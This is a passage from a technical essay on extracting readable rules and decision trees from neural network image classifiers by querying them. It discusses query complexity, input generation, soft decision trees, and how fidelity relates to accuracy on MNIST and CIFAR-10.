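- If the rules wrongly reject the image, the algorithm loosens one conjunction. Half the time it chooses a conjunction at random, and otherwise the one with the fewest literals that disagree with the image. It then deletes either one random literal or all the literals that disagree.
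- If the rules wrongly accept the image, the algorithm takes a conjunction that accepts it and adds a literal. Half the time this is a random literal that excludes the image, and otherwise the one that lowers the score most.

Suppose a conjunction requires pixel 1 to be white, pixel 2 black and pixel 3 white, and it wrongly rejects an image in which only pixel 1 matches. Deleting one literal would not be enough to accept the image, so Burkhardt and colleagues let the algorithm delete every literal that disagrees with it. When a conjunction wrongly accepts an image, adding one literal is always enough to exclude it. These repairs can cause errors on other images, so the algorithm keeps the rule set that did best on a separate validation set. After 600 steps without improvement, it starts again from a new random rule set.

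Finding the best literal to add takes the most computation, because the algorithm must compute how each of up to 784 candidates would change the score. Checking 10,000 images against 40 conjunctions of up to 784 literals takes up to 314 million comparisons, and repeating this for every candidate takes up to about 246 billion. A program can avoid much of the repetition by storing the results for the 39 conjunctions that stay the same, but it must still check up to 784 candidates against 10,000 images, or 7.8 million pairs, in a single step.

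Burkhardt and colleagues therefore score the candidates on a random batch of training images. A batch of 100 would cut the work a hundredfold but make the scores less reliable. An error rate of 10% measured on 100 images is typically off by about three percentage points, and many literals change the error by much less than that.

The computation needed for each step of local search grows linearly with the number of pixels, so local search can run on images that exact methods cannot handle. Burkhardt and colleagues ran it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 after reducing the images to black and white. They excluded exact learners because they take too long to run. Ordinary decision trees produced more accurate rules than local search. Local search also has trouble with parity, since a conjunction with only one of the two relevant literals is right no more often than a random guess.

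### Many inputs or the wrong kind of test

A shallow decision tree can fail on a function of 101 pixels as well as on one of 784, so the number of inputs is not the main obstacle. Suppose a network answers "yes" when most of 101 black-and-white pixels are white, and each pixel is white half the time, independently of the others. One unit with 101 equal weights can compute this. A tree of depth ten tests at most ten of the pixels in any image, and even the best such tree is right only about 60% of the time. Unlimited data and a perfect search would not improve its accuracy, because the other 91 pixels usually decide the result.

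Comparisons between inputs cause a similar problem. In Zilke's example, a unit needs two weights to check whether one input is at least as large as another. In the worst case, C4.5 needs a separate split for every training example, because tests on single inputs can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. If both inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a staircase with 50 leaves can reach 99% agreement. In Zilke's experiments on a five-input problem with several such comparisons, C4.5 produced 265 literals for a fidelity of about 92%, while DeepRED reached about 93% with 12. C4.5 did better than DeepRED on another five-input problem that was better suited to a tree, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference.

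Tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees, can use many inputs at once without any single tree becoming deep. For example, a vote among 101 trees that each test one pixel computes the majority function exactly. Vidal and Ferry describe ensembles as the dominant choice over single trees for complex prediction tasks. Replacing the greedy trees in an ensemble with optimal ones does not consistently improve it, which suggests that combining many trees matters more than the quality of the search.

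The proof about greedy trees and parity also applies to ensembles of greedy trees. In the example with 784 inputs and 60,000 images, an ensemble's error is still at least 91% of the error of a constant guess. Ensembles are also hard to read, like soft decision trees, except in special cases such as the majority function, where the whole vote reduces to one 51-of-101 rule.

Decision diagrams keep the simple tests but let branches merge. For parity over 16 pixels, a diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs 31 tests, while a tree needs 65,536 leaves. For the majority of 101 pixels, a diagram needs 2,601 tests. Merging branches also pools their examples, which reduces fragmentation. Vidal and Ferry list exact methods for learning these diagrams, but the learner still has to find the relevant pixels.

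None of these learners uses the fact that some pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, C4.5 would build the same tree with different pixel numbers, apart from ties, but a convolutional network would lose the local patterns its filters depend on. Al Iqbal objects that black-box extraction amounts to relearning a model that the network has already learned, with little benefit from the network. Craven and Shavlik's results count against this for small tables, because their extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned from the raw data. The objection is stronger for images, because the labels do not indicate which pixels are neighbours, so the learner needs more examples or more queries to compensate.

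## What queries cost and where they should be placed

Querying the network more often can make up for a weak learner if the queries are informative and take little compute in total. The total depends on the compute per query and the number of queries the learner needs, while how informative they are depends on which inputs the learner sends to the network.

### The price of a query

A full tree of depth ten has 1,023 internal nodes, and TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing the test at each. If all those inputs were new, the tree would take about a million queries. At an assumed rate of 1,000 images a second, the network would label them in 17 minutes.

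The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis also collects 1,000 inputs at each leaf before labelling it. This raises the number of nodes that need inputs to 2,047, which takes about two million queries and 34 minutes. MNIST would need fewer queries, because training images that reach a node count towards its 1,000. With 60,000 images and even splits, every node in the first six levels has enough training images, and the total falls to about 1.7 million queries. Craven's larger setting of 10,000 inputs per node would take up to 20 million queries, or less than six hours.

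Price therefore does little to explain why researchers have seldom applied black-box rule extraction to networks they trained themselves. It matters more when they have to pay a company to query its classifier. If the company charged $1 per thousand images, two million queries would cost about $2,000, and at a limit of ten queries a second they would take more than two days.

### How many queries a tree needs

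In learning theory, a membership query is a request for the label of a chosen input. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, study how many queries a learner needs to reconstruct a hidden function exactly. They assume that the function has n yes-or-no inputs and that a decision tree of depth at most d can compute it. Any method then needs on the order of 2^d × log n queries, so for a fixed depth, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels.

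A halving search can find a pixel that affects a network's label in few queries, even when the image has many pixels. Suppose a network labels image A a zero and image B not a zero, and the two differ in all 784 pixels. The search copies half of B's pixels into A and queries the network on the result. If the label changes, a pixel in the copied half made a difference. If it doesn't, one in the other half will once those pixels are copied too. By repeating this within the half that contains such a pixel, the search needs about ten queries to find a single pixel that can change the label, while testing the pixels one by one could take hundreds. For an image with 150,528 values, the search takes 18 queries. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon's algorithm also finds each relevant input with about log n queries.

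The number of queries grows much faster with depth, d, than with the number of inputs, n. The table gives the lower bound and the number of queries their randomised algorithm uses, 2^(2d) + 2^d × log n, for 784 inputs. The figures omit constants and some smaller factors, and are based on a rate of 1,000 queries a second.

| Depth | Lower bound | Time | Randomised algorithm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
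| 10 | 9.8 × 10^3 | 10 seconds | 1.1 × 10^6 | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^7 | 3 hours | 1.1 × 10^12 | 35 years |
| 30 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 4 months | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 million years |

The number of queries needed to extract a tree is polynomial in the tree's size, but a tree of depth d can have 2^d leaves. The exact tree for a convolutional network can have more leaves than any computer could store, so the polynomial bound doesn't make extracting it practical.

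### What the guarantees assume

Two results from the early 1990s showed that an algorithm that can make queries can learn decision trees in time polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the tree. The two algorithms rely on different assumptions, and neither outputs a tree.

Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm assumes yes-or-no inputs, a target that some tree with s leaves computes, and inputs drawn uniformly, which for a black-and-white image means tossing a fair coin for each pixel. It looks for sets of pixels whose parity (whether an odd number of them are white) tends to match the label. The Fourier coefficient of a set measures the match:

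coefficient = 2 × Prob(label = parity of the set) − 1.

For the two-pixel parity function that greedily grown trees fail to learn, the set of those two pixels has a coefficient of 1 and every other set has a coefficient of 0. There are 2^784 sets, but a small tree has few large coefficients. A leaf at depth k contributes to 2^k sets with a weight of 2^(−k) each, or 1 in total, so the absolute values of the coefficients of a tree with s leaves add up to at most s. The algorithm repeatedly divides the sets into two groups and discards any group with too little combined weight.

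Estimating that weight requires pairs of images that agree on some pixels and differ at random on others, so a fixed collection of examples is not enough. *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Feldman, 2002) points out that learners often cannot make membership queries, which ask for the label of a chosen input. Rule extraction can make them, because the network will label any image. But the algorithm's output is a weighted vote of parities, which is hardly more readable than the network.

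Bshouty's result in *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993) holds for any distribution of inputs. It adds equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either confirmation or an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. The output is a formula with three alternating layers of "and" and "or".

A black-box network cannot answer an equivalence query, so the learner usually compares its hypothesis with the network on random inputs instead. If they agree on all 300 inputs tested, the learner can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of inputs from the same source. This test takes almost no computation, and the source can be a collection of real photographs, though the result then applies only to photographs from that source.

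The remaining difficulty is that the running time of Bshouty's algorithm depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network on every possible input, including images that no camera would produce. A network might behave simply on photographs and chaotically on everything else. A small tree could then describe it well in practice, but the guaranteed running time would still depend on the enormous tree needed to match it on all inputs.

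### When the output has to be a tree

Requiring a readable tree makes the problem harder, even with unlimited queries. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) show that if a tree with s leaves computes a function, finding a tree of that size with at most a small constant share of errors is NP-hard, even when the learner can query the function and draw examples from any distribution.

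The proof starts from a function that outputs "yes" when exactly two inputs are on and that pair is on a list. For an extended version of this function, the size of the smallest tree depends on the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one member of every listed pair, and finding that set is a well-known hard problem. The learner may already know the list, and therefore the whole function, so more queries would not help. The result holds even if the learner starts with a larger tree that computes the function exactly.

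The problem remains hard even if a somewhat larger tree is acceptable. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the earlier result to trees that are only approximately the smallest. According to *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026), the hardness holds for any constant factor above the minimum size. Like the earlier hardness results, these concern only the worst case.

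Results are better for uniform inputs. *Open Problem* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that returns a tree with s leaves in almost polynomial time, n^(O(log log n)) when s is polynomial in n. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists was still open. Unlike the two older guarantees, this algorithm's guarantee also covers functions that no small tree computes exactly. The error is then at most ε above that of the best tree with s leaves, which is closer to what rule extraction needs.

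The algorithm chooses which inputs to test by their influence, the probability that changing a given input in a random example changes the label. For two-pixel parity, this identifies both relevant pixels immediately. An earlier version always put the most influential input at the root, while the newer one tries several of the most influential inputs there.

Measuring influence takes more queries than measuring information gain, because each image must be queried once unchanged and once for each changed pixel. Measuring all 784 influences directly on 1,000 images takes 785,000 queries. Repeating this at all 1,023 internal nodes of a tree of depth ten would take about 800 million queries, or nine days at the assumed speed. That is slow but possible, so this better way of choosing tests could still be used on small images.

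Assuming uniform inputs is a much more serious limitation. The 60,000 training images of MNIST, reduced to black and white, make up at most 6 × 10^(−232) of all possible black-and-white images of that size, so a tree could mislabel all of them and still have negligible error under the uniform distribution.

Theorists have tried to relax the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (2023) divides the input space into blocks in which some inputs have fixed values and the rest behave like fair coins, then runs a learner designed for uniform inputs in each block. This works if a few blocks describe the data well. In photographs, neighbouring pixels remain related even after many others have been fixed, so the method would need a very large number of very small blocks. In general, it also needs samples with chosen inputs held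 fixed, which for images would mean a supply of photographs with particular colours at particular pixels.

A learner could instead test whether the data satisfy its assumption before relying on it, which is called testable learning. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) finds that membership queries help little in this setting. If learning from random examples is hard without assuming that the target fits the chosen form, queries do not make testable learning easy. Researchers believe this is the case for decision trees. Photographs would fail a test for uniform inputs.

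### Pixels drawn one at a time

Craven thought uniform sampling reasonable for someone who wants equal fidelity across the whole input space, but he expected that in many domains no concise tree would achieve this. TREPAN therefore concentrates on inputs likely to occur, drawing each feature's value from a distribution estimated from the training data.

Drawing each input value separately keeps the individual values plausible, but not necessarily their combination. In a collection where half the images are entirely black and half entirely white, each pixel is white in half the images. Drawing 784 pixels separately from that distribution produces static, and the chance of getting either of the two images that actually occur is about 2 × 10^(−236).

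Static can still be useful for some purposes. If each pixel of a 28×28 image is white half the time, the 3×3 vertical bar from the earlier example appears 1.3 times per image on average, so many queries would contain a bar and many would not. A specific 5×5 pattern appears in only about one image in 58,000, and a specific 10×10 pattern in one in 3.5 × 10^27. Static may thus reveal a good deal about a network that detects small textures, but a network that responds only to whole shapes would give nearly every query the same label.

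If every split divided MNIST evenly, a node at depth ten would hold about 59 real images. TREPAN would add 941 constructed ones and use all 1,000 to choose the node's label. If the real images were mostly 3s but the network labelled most of the constructed ones "8", the node would get the label "8".

Craven's later version makes this less likely by re-estimating the distributions at each node. If most images at the node are 3s, the constructed images will resemble a speckled average of 3s instead of plain static. That might be enough for the network to recognise the shape if the digits are centred. In photographs, objects appear in many positions, so the average of a class is close to a blur, and the speckled version would contain very little of the object.

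### Experiments with generated data

Tests on tabular data suggest that generating each feature separately can do harm even with far fewer features than an image has. In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) compared ways of generating inputs on 30 data sets with continuous features. They trained a random forest or boosted trees (both ensembles of decision trees) on 100 or 400 rows, used that model to label new inputs, and trained a readable model on the original and new rows together. When the readable model was a decision tree, most generators brought the total to 100,000 rows.

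With 400 original rows, uniform sampling and TREPAN's method of modelling each feature separately both tended to make size-limited trees less accurate than training on the original rows alone. Four generators that start from real rows and stay close to them improved both accuracy and fidelity. One of them, SMOTE, creates a new row with values between those of an existing row and one of its nearest neighbours. Another, kernel density estimation over all features together (KDE), in effect adds a little noise to existing rows.

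Arzamasov and colleagues also tested algorithms that look for a single good rule. They scored a rule by multiplying the share of cases it covers by the difference between the target class's share of those cases and its share of all cases. If the class makes up 35% of all cases, a rule that covers 20% of cases, 80% of them in the class, scores 9%. The table shows the average scores for one such algorithm with labels from boosted trees.

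| Source of new inputs | 100 original rows | 400 original rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Each feature separately, as in TREPAN | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| SMOTE | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| KDE | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Real rows without their labels | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Real rows did best, and they also tended to beat KDE when the readable model was a tree, even though there were fewer than 10,000 real rows. The differences are small, and the scores measure performance on the true labels, not agreement with the black box. The tests included no raw images, and no black box was a neural network. Still, this ranking is what one would expect if relationships between features matter, and pixels are far more closely related than most table columns.

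The same paper lists 21 earlier pedagogical methods, published between 1994 and 2021. It classifies eight of them as drawing each feature separately and seven as using only the existing data. A researcher who applied a generator from this literature to photographs would therefore probably have got static. Only three of the earlier papers compared their method with another pedagogical one, so researchers could easily have missed this weakness.

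Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, measured how much worse rule extraction does without real data. Their method evolves rule sets over 200 generations, combining and altering them and favouring those that agree with the network. The network had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and classified patients from three clinical tables (breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes). In one experiment, the method learned rules from the original rows with the network's labels, while in another it used the same number of synthetic rows, with each value chosen at random within its feature's range.

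They trained each network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and kept the more extreme cases for a separate test. The table shows results on new cases from the middle range, averaged over the three splits.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Rules from real rows | Rules from synthetic rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.8% | 92.8% | 87.8% |
| Heart disease | 89.0% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | 73.4% | 71.8% | 70.2% |

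Using synthetic inputs lowered accuracy by about five points on two data sets and by less than two on the third. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network's decision boundaries are inaccurate where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduce them. They present the result as evidence that extraction is feasible without the original data, which is fair for these tables.

Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, so the rules may have imitated the network better than the table suggests, but only in regions of the input space with few patients. For images, almost all randomly chosen inputs would fall in regions with few real images. They leave convolutional networks to future work.

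### Better inputs for an image classifier

Real photographs without labels are the obvious alternative. Craven recommended using unlabelled examples where they are plentiful, as with DNA sequences, because the network can label them, and photographs are at least as plentiful. The same photograph can be used at every level of a tree, so if the splits are even, a tree with 1,024 leaves needs about a million photographs to have 1,000 at each leaf.

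Branches that few pictures reach are harder to fill with examples. If one picture in 10,000 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 for it takes about ten million queries. TREPAN avoids this search by constructing inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to the node.

A learner restricted to existing pictures also loses the freedom to construct its own inputs, which is what makes queries powerful. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) gives an upper bound of 2^(O(k)) × (d + log n) queries for learning a tree with k leaves from a fixed set of n points with d features. The bound is exponential in k, so for a collection the size of MNIST it quickly exceeds 60,000 as k grows. It is then simpler to label every image, which takes a minute at the assumed speed.

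Real pictures also cannot separate features that always occur together. If every wolf in the collection stands in snow, a rule about snow and a rule about wolves fit the labels equally well. The network's output for a picture of a wolf with the snow removed would show which rule it uses.

Altered photographs can provide this evidence while staying fairly close to the originals. Shifting each MNIST digit by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically gives 25 versions, or 1.5 million images, nearly as many as the full tree of depth ten requires. Hiding or replacing patches, as LIME does, can show which of two objects matters. But a grey rectangle in a forest is unusual too, and the network may respond to the rectangle rather than to the absence of what it covers.

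The generators that did well on tables do not work as easily on photographs. Interpolating between the rows of two similar patients usually gives a row that describes a possible patient, but blending two dog photographs gives something like a double exposure, with parts of two dogs in different places. Blending should work better for centred digits or faces, where the same features tend to fall on the same pixels.

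A generative model, meaning a network trained to produce new images like those in a collection, could in principle supply any number of realistic images. Craven's TREPAN allows this, since it can draw its inputs from any model of the data. But it is hard to make the generated images meet the conditions at a node, such as ten pixels with specified brightness. The simplest approach is to generate images and discard those that don't fit, but where the conditions are rarely met, most images would be discarded. Producing an image may also take longer than classifying it. At one image per second, two million would take about 23 days.

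The surrogate would also inherit the generator's gaps. If the generator never produced wolves without snow, the learner would face the same ambiguity as with real photographs. Someone who wants rules about a classifier's behaviour on ordinary photographs should probably start with real photographs, add targeted alterations where the rules remain ambiguous, and test the rules on real photographs the learner has not used.

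### Queries to recurrent networks

Query-based extraction has been more practical for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used a network's answers to queries to build a finite automaton in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence based on its final state.

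They used L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It queries the labels of chosen sequences, builds a candidate automaton, and revises it when given a counterexample. For an automaton with n states, k symbols and counterexamples of length up to m, L* needs on the order of k × m × n² membership queries. With 10 states, two symbols and counterexamples of length 20, it needs about 4,000. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) counts techniques based on learning automata among the most powerful for exact learning with membership and equivalence queries.

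Choosing where to place queries is also easier with a small alphabet. With two symbols, there are only 2,046 sequences of length one to ten, so a learner can query all of them. Any sequence of brackets is a proper input for a network that checks whether brackets balance, but an image classifier is not meant to classify a random grid of pixels.

Weiss and colleagues' method is only partly pedagogical, though, because it looks for counterexamples by comparing the proposed automaton with a simplified map of the network's hidden states. The black-box part of the method therefore has the same difficulty with equivalence queries as Bshouty's algorithm, and Weiss and colleagues overcame it by looking inside the network.

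L* would be impractical for convolutional networks even if it treated each image as a sequence of pixels. To detect the vertical bar, an automaton that reads a 28×28 black-and-white image row by row must track, for each possible position in the row, whether it has read no part of a bar, its first row, or its first two rows. Because bars cannot begin in adjacent columns of the same row, there are about 89 million possible combinations. The automaton needs a different state for each, while the convolutional rule for the same bar has nine literals.

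## How much of the network's behaviour the rules reproduce

A surrogate can be unfaithful even if the queries used to build it are well placed and take little compute. Measuring how faithful it is requires fitting it and comparing its labels with the network's, which few researchers have done for convolutional networks. Most of the results are for handwritten digits, which are probably the easiest images for rules about pixels because they are centred and nearly black and white.

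### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) chose to give up on understanding what individual hidden units do and instead used a convolutional network to train a decision tree. They did this because a tree reaches each label through a short sequence of decisions about the image itself.

Each inner node i of a soft decision tree has a filter w_i as large as the image, with one weight per pixel, and a constant b_i. An image x goes down the right branch with probability

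p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i)),

where x·w_i is the weighted sum of the pixels and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how sharp the decisions are. If the weighted sum plus b_i comes to 2, the image goes right with probability 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.998 when β is 3. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, which training chooses and which does not depend on the image.

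Frosst and Hinton chose the depth of the tree in advance and adjusted all the filters and leaves together by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks. The tree therefore doesn't have to commit to one test at a time, as a greedy learner does. For an image with target probabilities T_k, training reduces

−Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) × Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ,

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ and Q_k^ℓ is the probability that the leaf gives to digit k. The loss is small when the likely leaves favour the right digits. (The paper prints the formula with an extra logarithm around the sum, which must be a mistake because the sum is negative.)

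Training tended to get stuck when a node sent nearly every image the same way. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. They halved the penalty at each level down the tree, because uneven splits may be appropriate at deeper nodes.

"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" trained one tree of depth eight on the true MNIST labels and another on a blend of those labels and a convolutional network's predictions.

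| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft tree, true labels only | 94.45% |
| Soft tree, blended with the network's predictions | 96.76% |
| Convolutional network | 99.21% |

Training the tree partly on the network's predictions closed just under half of the gap between the tree and the network. This is less direct evidence of imitation than it seems, because the training target also included the true labels. A purely pedagogical method would have used only the network's outputs.

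### Why the nodes are not rules

A soft tree of depth eight has 255 inner nodes with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights in total. The explanation of a single label is the eight filters on one path, which together have 6,272 weights. An M-of-N test is a special case of such a node, in which N literals have equal weight and the rest have none. A person can remember a rule like "at least two of these three", but can't put a sum of 784 differently weighted pixels into a similarly simple sentence.

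Some of the filters make sense as pictures. In a smaller tree of depth four, one node separates only 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where a stroke would close the open ends of a 3. A node near the root separates several digits from several others, which is harder to put into words.

Soft branching complicates even the path used to explain a prediction. Frosst and Hinton took the label from the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but it would have made every filter in the tree part of every explanation. The most probable leaf is not always the one a reader would reach by taking the likelier branch at each node. Suppose the root sends an image left with probability 0.6 and the next node splits evenly, so that each leaf on the left has probability 0.3. If the node on the right sends the image to one of its leaves with probability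 0.9, that leaf has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and is the most probable. The explanation then includes the less likely branch at the root. Such cases are rarer when the branch probabilities are closer to 0 or 1.

### Ordinary trees fitted to a network's scores

Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, used ordinary decision trees, in which each node tests one pixel. Their convolutional network had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 1,024 units, and classified 99.25% of the MNIST test images correctly. They believed they were the first to distil a deep network into such trees for problems with several classes. If the network's scores count as outputs, their trees meet all four conditions for pedagogical extraction from a convolutional network, so the comparison by Burkhardt and colleagues is not the only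 example.

The scores are logits, the numbers that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. In an example from the paper, a network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", 10^(−6) for "cow" and 10^(−9) for "car". A tree trained on these probabilities would treat the last two as zero. On the logit scale, "dog" leads "cat" by 2.2, "cat" leads "cow" by 11.5 and "cow" leads "car" by 6.9, so a tree trained on logits also learns how the network ranks the wrong answers. Taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers the differences between logits, so the method doesn't need access to the network's interior.

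Liu and colleagues treated the task as predicting ten logits at once. CART chooses the split that most reduces the squared error in the logits. Each leaf stores the average logits of its training images, and the class with the highest average becomes the label. This criterion differs slightly from fidelity. In the dog example, an error of 3 in the logit for "car" counts as much as an error of 3 in the logit for "dog", although only the error in "dog" could change the label.

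The table compares these trees with trees that CART learned from the true labels, using the better of two splitting criteria at each depth.

| Maximum depth | Tree fitted to the network's logits | Tree fitted to the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.19% | 68.49% |
| 7 | 76.85% | 75.34% |
| 8 | 81.25% | 80.07% |
| 9 | 85.12% | 83.04% |
| 10 | 86.55% | 84.50% |
| No limit | 88.28% | 87.4% |

The network helped at every depth, but only by one to three points. Liu and colleagues stopped at depth ten because they considered deeper trees extremely hard for people to understand. A full tree of depth ten is already hard to understand as a whole, since it has 1,024 leaves, though any single path has only ten tests.

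The last row shows that removing the limit on tree size raised accuracy by less than two points and left the tree 11 points behind the network. A tree without a limit keeps splitting until the images in each leaf have the same logits, which in practice means about one image per leaf. It should therefore match the network on nearly all of the 55,000 training images, but it still mislabels almost an eighth of new ones. The larger tree helped little because there were no more training images to split. Liu and colleagues labelled only the existing training images, so a method that queried the network on many more images, as TREPAN does with constructed inputs, might have done better.

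### How much fidelity the accuracies allow

Neither Frosst and Hinton nor Liu and colleagues reported fidelity. Anyone with both Frosst and Hinton's tree and the network could have measured it by comparing the two models' labels on the test images. *From explanation to intervention*, a paper on networks for radiology, states that a meaningful measurement was impossible because the tree was trained on the network's predictions, but the comparison can be made however the tree was trained. Even without the models, the accuracies leave little doubt about what it would show.

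Suppose that the network is right on a share a of the test images and the surrogate on a share b. Both must be right on at least a + b − 1 of the images, and there they agree. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least |a − b| of the images. Therefore

a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

| Surrogate for a network on MNIST | Accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
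|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, true labels only | 94.45% | 93.66% | 95.24% |
| Soft tree, blended targets | 96.76% | 95.97% | 97.55% |
| Ordinary tree, depth 10 | 86.55% | 85.80% | 87.30% |
| Ordinary tree, no limit | 88.28% | 87.53% | 89.03% |

Training the soft tree on the network's predictions instead of the true labels raised its fidelity by at least 0.7 points. This is the gap between the lowest possible fidelity of the tree trained on predictions and the highest possible fidelity of the tree trained on true labels.

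The tree in the first row was trained independently of the network, yet it agrees with the network on about 94% or 95% of the images. Fidelity of 95% would therefore not show that a tree extracted by querying the network reproduces the network's behaviour better than an independently trained one.

The width of each range is twice the error rate of the more accurate model. Frosst and Hinton's network misclassified 79 of the 10,000 test images, and those 79 images account for the whole 1.58-point range. The tree's fidelity would be 97.55% if it reproduced all of these errors and 95.97% if it reproduced none. The more accurate the network, the less its fidelity score can distinguish a surrogate that imitates it from one that is merely accurate. A more informative test would report agreement separately on the images that the network gets wrong.

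For a less accurate network, the bounds are too wide to be very informative. Liu and colleagues also fitted trees to a network that predicts the outcome of the board game Connect 4. The network was right 86.62% of the time and the tree of depth ten was right 73.42% of the time, so the two could agree anywhere from 60% to 87% of the time.

### The same learner with and without the network's layers

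Burkhardt and colleagues measured fidelity directly, calling it "similarity". They tested two rule learners, their stochastic local search with 40 conjunctions and an ordinary decision tree, and used each in two ways. In the black-box version, the learner received only the images and the network's labels. In the layer-by-layer version, it learned rules that reproduce the output of each filter, and the outputs of those rules became the inputs for the next layer's rules, up to the final label. Mistakes in early layers therefore carried over into later ones.

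Each task was to tell one class from the other nine. Burkhardt and colleagues balanced the images so that half belonged to the chosen class, which means a constant answer would be right half the time. They repeated each experiment three times for each of the ten classes. The table gives the average fidelity on test images.

| Data set | Local search, black box | Local search, layer by layer | Tree, black box | Tree, layer by layer |
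|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68% | 73% | 67% | 83% |

Layer-by-layer extraction was more faithful than black-box extraction in every case. On the digits and clothing, the difference was about five percentage points, and the black-box rules still matched the network on most images. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the black-box rules matched the network on only about two thirds of the images, while always giving the same answer would have matched it on about half. The layer-by-layer trees did about 15 percentage points better than the black-box rules on these photographs.

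Part of this advantage comes from the learner's far easier problem. The network's filters covered only 2×2 pixels and moved two pixels at a time. A black-and-white digit has only 16 possible patches of that size, so 40 conjunctions are more than enough to reproduce a filter exactly. Each 28×28 image also supplies 196 labelled patches, while the black-box learner gets only one label per image.

Burkhardt and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 conjunctions with both versions of the local search, and neither became more accurate beyond five. Like the result from Liu and colleagues' tree without a depth limit, this is evidence against the idea that a stricter limit on size caused most of the loss. A large and faithful rule set could still exist, since the search may have been too weak to find it.

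### Accuracy in the same experiment

The accuracies, measured against the true labels, tell a less tidy story than the fidelities.

| Data set | Learner | Network | Rules from true labels | Black-box rules | Layer-by-layer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Local search | 91% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| MNIST | Tree | 91% | 94% | 89% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Local search | 90% | 85% | 85% | 88% |
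| Fashion-MNIST | Tree | 90% | 88% | 87% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local search | 70% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tree | 70% | 58% | 61% | 66% |

With trees, the layer-by-layer rules were significantly more accurate than the black-box rules on all three data sets, though by only one or two points on the digits and Fashion-MNIST. With local search, the difference was significant only on Fashion-MNIST.

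Burkhardt and colleagues also ran the local search with the labels reversed, so that it had to describe, for example, what is not a 1. This can be harder to do with a list of conjunctions. "A and B, or C and D" has two conjunctions, but its negation needs four. A decision tree only has to swap the labels on its leaves. With reversed labels, the layer-by-layer rules were significantly more accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, by four or five points, but not on CIFAR-10.

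In their 2020 preprint, Burkhardt and colleagues claimed a clear lead in accuracy over the black-box rules on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without this restriction. In the journal version, they describe the methods as comparable on those two data sets but still claim a clear lead for reversed labels.

A tree can also significantly outperform the network. On MNIST, the tree trained on the true labels reached 94% and the network 91%, although the article's text states that the rule learners did worse than the network on every data set. The same tree learner reached only 89% when it trained on the network's labels, because it also learned the network's mistakes. Craven's standard is that rule extraction is worth the trouble where networks predict better than trees. This network did not meet that standard, and anyone who wanted a readable digit classifier could have fitted a tree to the data.

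### How many mistakes the rules copied

Because there are only two possible labels, these figures also show how often the rules repeated the network's mistakes. Two models that are both wrong must have given the same wrong label. If w is the share of images on which both are wrong, then

fidelity = a + b − 1 + 2w.

On CIFAR-10, the network classifies 70% of the images correctly, the black-box tree classifies 61% correctly, and the two agree on 67%. If w is the share of images on which the tree repeats the network's mistake, then 0.67 = 0.70 + 0.61 − 1 + 2w, so w is 0.18. The network is wrong on 30% of the images, so the tree repeats about 60% of its mistakes. A tree of the same accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the network's would repeat 39%. The layer-by-layer trees repeat about 78%.

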